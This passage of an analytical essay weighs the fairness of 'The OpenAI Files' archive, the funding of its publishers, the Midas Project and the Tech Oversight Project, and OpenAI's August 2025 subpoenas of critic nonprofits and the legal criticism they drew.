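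The departure agreements are a clearer case, because the archive leaves out a fact that bears directly on the charge. The home page quotes Vox's report on the threat to departing employees' equity but omits that OpenAI backed down once the terms became public. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, later called the episode the company's most significant crisis and said that it had recognised and corrected the mistake. Mowshowitz, who rarely gives OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, agreed that it had acted quickly to do the right thing. Nothing on the page is false, since the archive's heading is in the past tense and the quotation is dated, but a reader could easily think that the threat still stood.

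The OpenAI Files quotes OpenAI's own words, but as evidence against the company. It also describes OpenAI's position in order to dispute it. It predicts that OpenAI "will claim that the nonprofit is retaining control" and concedes that "in some limited sense it is", then argues that the mission could still lose out. The quotation under the heading "Now" predates the May 2025 plan. The comparison holds because that plan kept the balancing duty the quotation describes, but a newer statement would have been fairer to OpenAI.

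The OpenAI Files mostly marks its inferences about the restructuring as inferences. It describes OpenAI as "potentially disempowering" the nonprofit and says that its mission "may still be sidelined". It is less careful about Altman. Its summary of findings states as fact that he repeatedly lied to board members, and Haworth said the same in the Tech Oversight Project's press release. Former colleagues did make that accusation, but Altman disputes that he meant to deceive anyone.

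The links to sources partly answer this criticism, because a reader who doubts a quotation can open the original and read it in context. But readers can't use the links to find what the compilers left out, and some of the material has no public original. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reported that the archive's sources included confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees and other people close to the company. That seems to conflict with the site's description of its contents as "publicly documented concerns". The archive does not necessarily print secret testimony, since the compilers could have used private conversations to decide which public documents to look for. But readers can't tell how far those conversations shaped the selection.

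The publishers can fairly answer the complaint that they hid their purpose by pointing to the site itself. Its first sentence says that it collects concerns, and it ends with a list of reforms. Some early reports mentioned both the collection and the proposals. NASCUS's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ Push for Oversight in the Race to AGI* (2025), a news item from an American association of credit union regulators, called the archive "an archival project" and gave one of its goals as proposing "a path forward" for OpenAI and other AI leaders, so its readers could see that the compilers wanted change. Johnston's remark about letting readers draw their own conclusions is harder to defend, because the publishers draw conclusions for them on the site.

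The OpenAI Files justifies its focus on OpenAI alone by arguing that the company's mission is so large that it "ought to hold themselves to an unusually high standard". The focus can also be defended on legal grounds. OpenAI began as a charity with a duty to the public, a promise Google and Meta never made, so a record of their broken commitments would be a different kind of document.

OpenAI has also had more public conflict among its own people than its main rivals. Its board fired its chief executive, and a group of insiders complained to *The New York Times*. That gives a compiler far more to quote, which is a sound reason to start with OpenAI but doesn't show that it behaves worse than the others. A company whose former employees all kept quiet would have a thinner file, whatever it had done. The archive can support claims about how OpenAI changed over ten years, but comparing OpenAI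 with Anthropic or Google DeepMind would require a similar search of their records.

### Who pays the two groups

On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, a user called periodjet commented under a link titled *The OpenAI Files* that the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project got most of their money from technology billionaires "rather than individual donors as publicly claimed". According to periodjet, the Midas Project relied almost entirely on Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype, who provided more than $150,000 through his Survival and Flourishing Fund. The user put the Tech Oversight Project's budget at $782,036 and said most of it came from the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes.

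The figure for the Midas Project looks like a misreading of a grant application. In a comment reproduced on his Manifund profile page, Tyler Johnston wrote that the group's biggest institutional grant so far was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He was trying to raise another $119,000, the part of his basic request that the fund had not met. The two sums total $150,000, so the commenter may have mistaken the amount Johnston requested for the amount he received.

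The group's income also casts doubt on the commenter's figure. Johnston told Field that anyone could look up its Form 990, the annual return that American nonprofits file with the tax authorities, and see that it had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year. The commenter's figure is more than twice that. Still, if all $31,000 of Tallinn's money arrived in that year, it made up at least two-fifths of the group's income.

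Tallinn probably did not give the Midas Project more money in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommends about $34 million in grants, all from Tallinn, and its table of recipients does not include the Midas Project. The fund says the table covers most of the round, so it could omit a grant.

The commenter gave no source for the Tech Oversight Project's budget or for the two donors' part in it, so both remain allegations. The commenter also said that all of the group's leaders had worked for the Democratic Party, which fits Haworth's career. The group's politics are a reason to expect hostility to large technology companies, but not to think that the group misquoted them.

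It is also unclear which public claim about individual donors the commenter had in mind. On its Every.org fundraising page, The Midas Project makes a narrower promise. It says that it does not accept direct corporate contributions from companies in the industries it monitors, or contributions from their leaders, and that it may refuse any gift that could compromise its editorial independence. The promise does not mention people who only invest in those companies.

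That gap matters because Tallinn invested in Anthropic, leading its first large funding round in 2021. One of the archive's two publishers had therefore taken a grant from an investor in an OpenAI competitor, which the Hacker News comment does not mention. Omidyar would raise the same question only if he both funds the Tech Oversight Project and holds a stake in Anthropic, and the comment documents neither.

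The Decoder quoted an OpenAI attorney who wanted to know whether the backers of the company's nonprofit critics "hold direct equity stakes in competitors". The question was about a wider set of campaign groups, not the archive.

Tallinn's investment in Anthropic does not contradict the archive's independence statement, which rules out money or support from Anthropic "or any other OpenAI competitor". Tallinn owns part of Anthropic, but he is neither Anthropic nor a competitor himself. However, a reader would be wrong to conclude from the statement that nobody with a stake in a competitor had paid the authors.

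This is more uncomfortable because The OpenAI Files faults Altman for playing down his indirect financial interests in OpenAI, and his statement that he had no equity may also have been literally true. By that standard, the home page should have named the archive's donors next to the independence statement, but it names none. The two cases differ in scale and power. Altman could influence deals that affected his own wealth, whereas a $31,000 grant gives an investor no obvious control over what a campaign group writes, and any effect of the archive on Anthropic's value would be hard to detect. Naming the donors would have been easy and would have removed the objection.

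Tallinn's fund also supports other people in this dispute. Its 2025 announcement lists recommended grants of $516,000 to Encode and $150,000 to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), both of which OpenAI subpoenaed. Mowshowitz, who defended Encode at length, was one of three evaluators on the track that accounted for $504,000 of Encode's sum. He had criticised OpenAI for years, so the connection probably explains little about his opinion, but it is relevant to his account of the subpoenas.

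The fund also recommended $783,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and The Verge has had a series of Tarbell fellows, according to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. Semafor reported that the fellows, who are mostly early in their careers, have complete editorial independence. Its account does not link the fellowships to the articles on the archive by Field, who was The Verge's senior AI reporter. David Sacks, who advised the Trump White House on AI, and the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt have claimed more broadly that a few rich donors finance much of the campaigning about AI risk, but they were not referring to the archive specifically.

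### The subpoenas of August 2025

OpenAI itself mainly suspected Musk. On the evening of 19 August 2025, Johnston's roommate messaged him that a man was knocking at their door in Oklahoma with legal documents. Johnston was travelling in California and eventually received the documents by email. They were two 15-page subpoenas, one for the Midas Project and one for Johnston personally. OpenAI had issued them in its lawsuit with Musk, although neither Johnston nor the Midas Project was a party to the case.

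Some of the requests concerned possible links to Musk or to Meta. Musk had reportedly tried to involve Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in a bid for OpenAI. Other requests were much broader. OpenAI asked for all of the Midas Project's funding sources, including how much each donor gave and when, and for every document about OpenAI's governance or structure, any possible change to them, and any potential investment in OpenAI by a for-profit company. Johnston wrote that this amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public with whom the group had discussed the restructuring.

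That request covered the confidential conversations behind the archive. If Johnston had complied in full, OpenAI would have learned which of its former employees had talked to him, little more than a year after the dispute over its departure agreements. The Midas Project had also helped organise an open letter asking OpenAI to be transparent about the restructuring, and the group's records included private information about some of the more than 10,000 signatories.

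Field found that at least seven nonprofits reported receiving subpoenas. The Tech Oversight Project, the archive's other publisher, had not reported one by October. This is weak evidence that the archive did not prompt OpenAI's subpoenas, since a company pursuing its publishers would probably have subpoenaed both.

Kwon explained the company's reasons in posts on X that October. He wrote that Musk was trying to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit, and that after Musk sued, several organisations, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had run campaigns backing his opposition to the restructuring. OpenAI wanted to know who was paying them and whether anyone was coordinating their work. Kwon responded to the complaint that the requests were too broad by saying that lawyers ordinarily begin by asking for "all" documents and then negotiate.

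Johnston replied that the group was 19 months old and had never spoken to Musk or taken money from him. Landymore reported in Futurism, in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*, that Johnston also said the group had criticized Musk for running xAI so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison". Kwon had a small point about the dates, because Musk first sued OpenAI in February 2024, around when Johnston founded the Midas Project. But many people objected to the restructuring, and one of the group's early campaigns was about an AI coding startup unrelated to Musk's case. Kwon offered no evidence of payment or contact in the posts Mowshowitz reprinted.

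OpenAI had very thin evidence linking Musk to another group, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. It suspected a link because the coalition's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. According to The Decoder, the elderly couple behind the company said they had named it after the street, which used to be called Tesla Street. OpenAI also subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation, even though the foundation had told OpenAI's representatives months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

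Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI, gave the most detailed legal criticism. Page accepted that OpenAI could seek some information from outsiders, because it had filed counterclaims accusing Musk of harassment. But he said such requests had to be well founded and narrow, and he thought these were neither. Kwon had defended the subpoena to Encode on the grounds that Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case, but Page noted that the Midas Project, LASST and the campaign group Ekō had filed none. He argued that the groups were linked by their campaigns against the restructuring, and he listed the archive's website as one of those campaigns. Page was not neutral either, because he had worked with several of the groups on the Not For Private Gain letter.

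Field mentioned no such connection for James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell. He told her it was "really hard" to see how the question of whether Musk had funded these nonprofits was relevant to the lawsuit. He expected the demands to discourage criticism, because complying meant long searches and high legal fees, and fighting them in court would be just as expensive. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay those fees.

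In August a judge who had allowed OpenAI to look into Musk's attempts to acquire it said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery" that the company was attempting. Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reported on 29 August that a federal magistrate judge had, at least temporarily, blocked further inquiry into Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company and any part Meta had played in it. These reports show a judge worried about the scope of OpenAI's discovery, but neither describes a ruling on the Midas Project's subpoena or a finding that OpenAI had treated Johnston improperly.

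Achiam's criticism carries particular weight because he worked for OpenAI when he made it. Responding to Calvin's account of the subpoena to Encode, he wrote that "this doesn't seem great", and that saying so might put his career at risk. He thought Musk was "certainly out to get us" and praised his colleagues' intentions, but warned the company against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". The subpoena to Encode asked for all documents about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that the subpoena to Johnston did not mention.

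Observers disagreed about how unusual OpenAI's conduct was. The journalist Timothy Lee called it "scorched-earth" and said that in 20 years of covering such cases he had never heard of a company behaving this way. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought the label "extremely hyperbolic". Lee also said OpenAI might simply have hired aggressive lawyers and not watched them closely. Kwon's posts make that less likely, because he defended the requests rather than blaming the lawyers.

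The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* quotes Johnston suggesting that OpenAI might have wanted to bury the group in paperwork while the attorneys general of California and Delaware were deciding whether to approve the restructuring. No published document shows that motive, and OpenAI gave a different one.

The effect on the Midas Project is better established, and it does not depend on what OpenAI intended. Johnston found a lawyer, learned that he did not have to produce everything, and had avoided handing over the full set of documents when Field's article appeared. But when he tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field, "and that's another way of constraining speech." In 2026 The Chronicle of Philanthropy still counted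 the subpoenas among the things that unsettled nonprofit leaders about the company and its foundation.

Neither the subpoenas nor Kwon's posts dispute any statement in the archive. OpenAI asked who had paid its critics and whom they had talked to, but the answers could not have shown whether Murati said the words the archive attributes to her or whether the board had dealt with its members' conflicts of interest. Judith Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, thought the subpoenas were drawing attention away from the restructuring. She told Field that the public was getting a story about legal demands and not about "what's really at stake".
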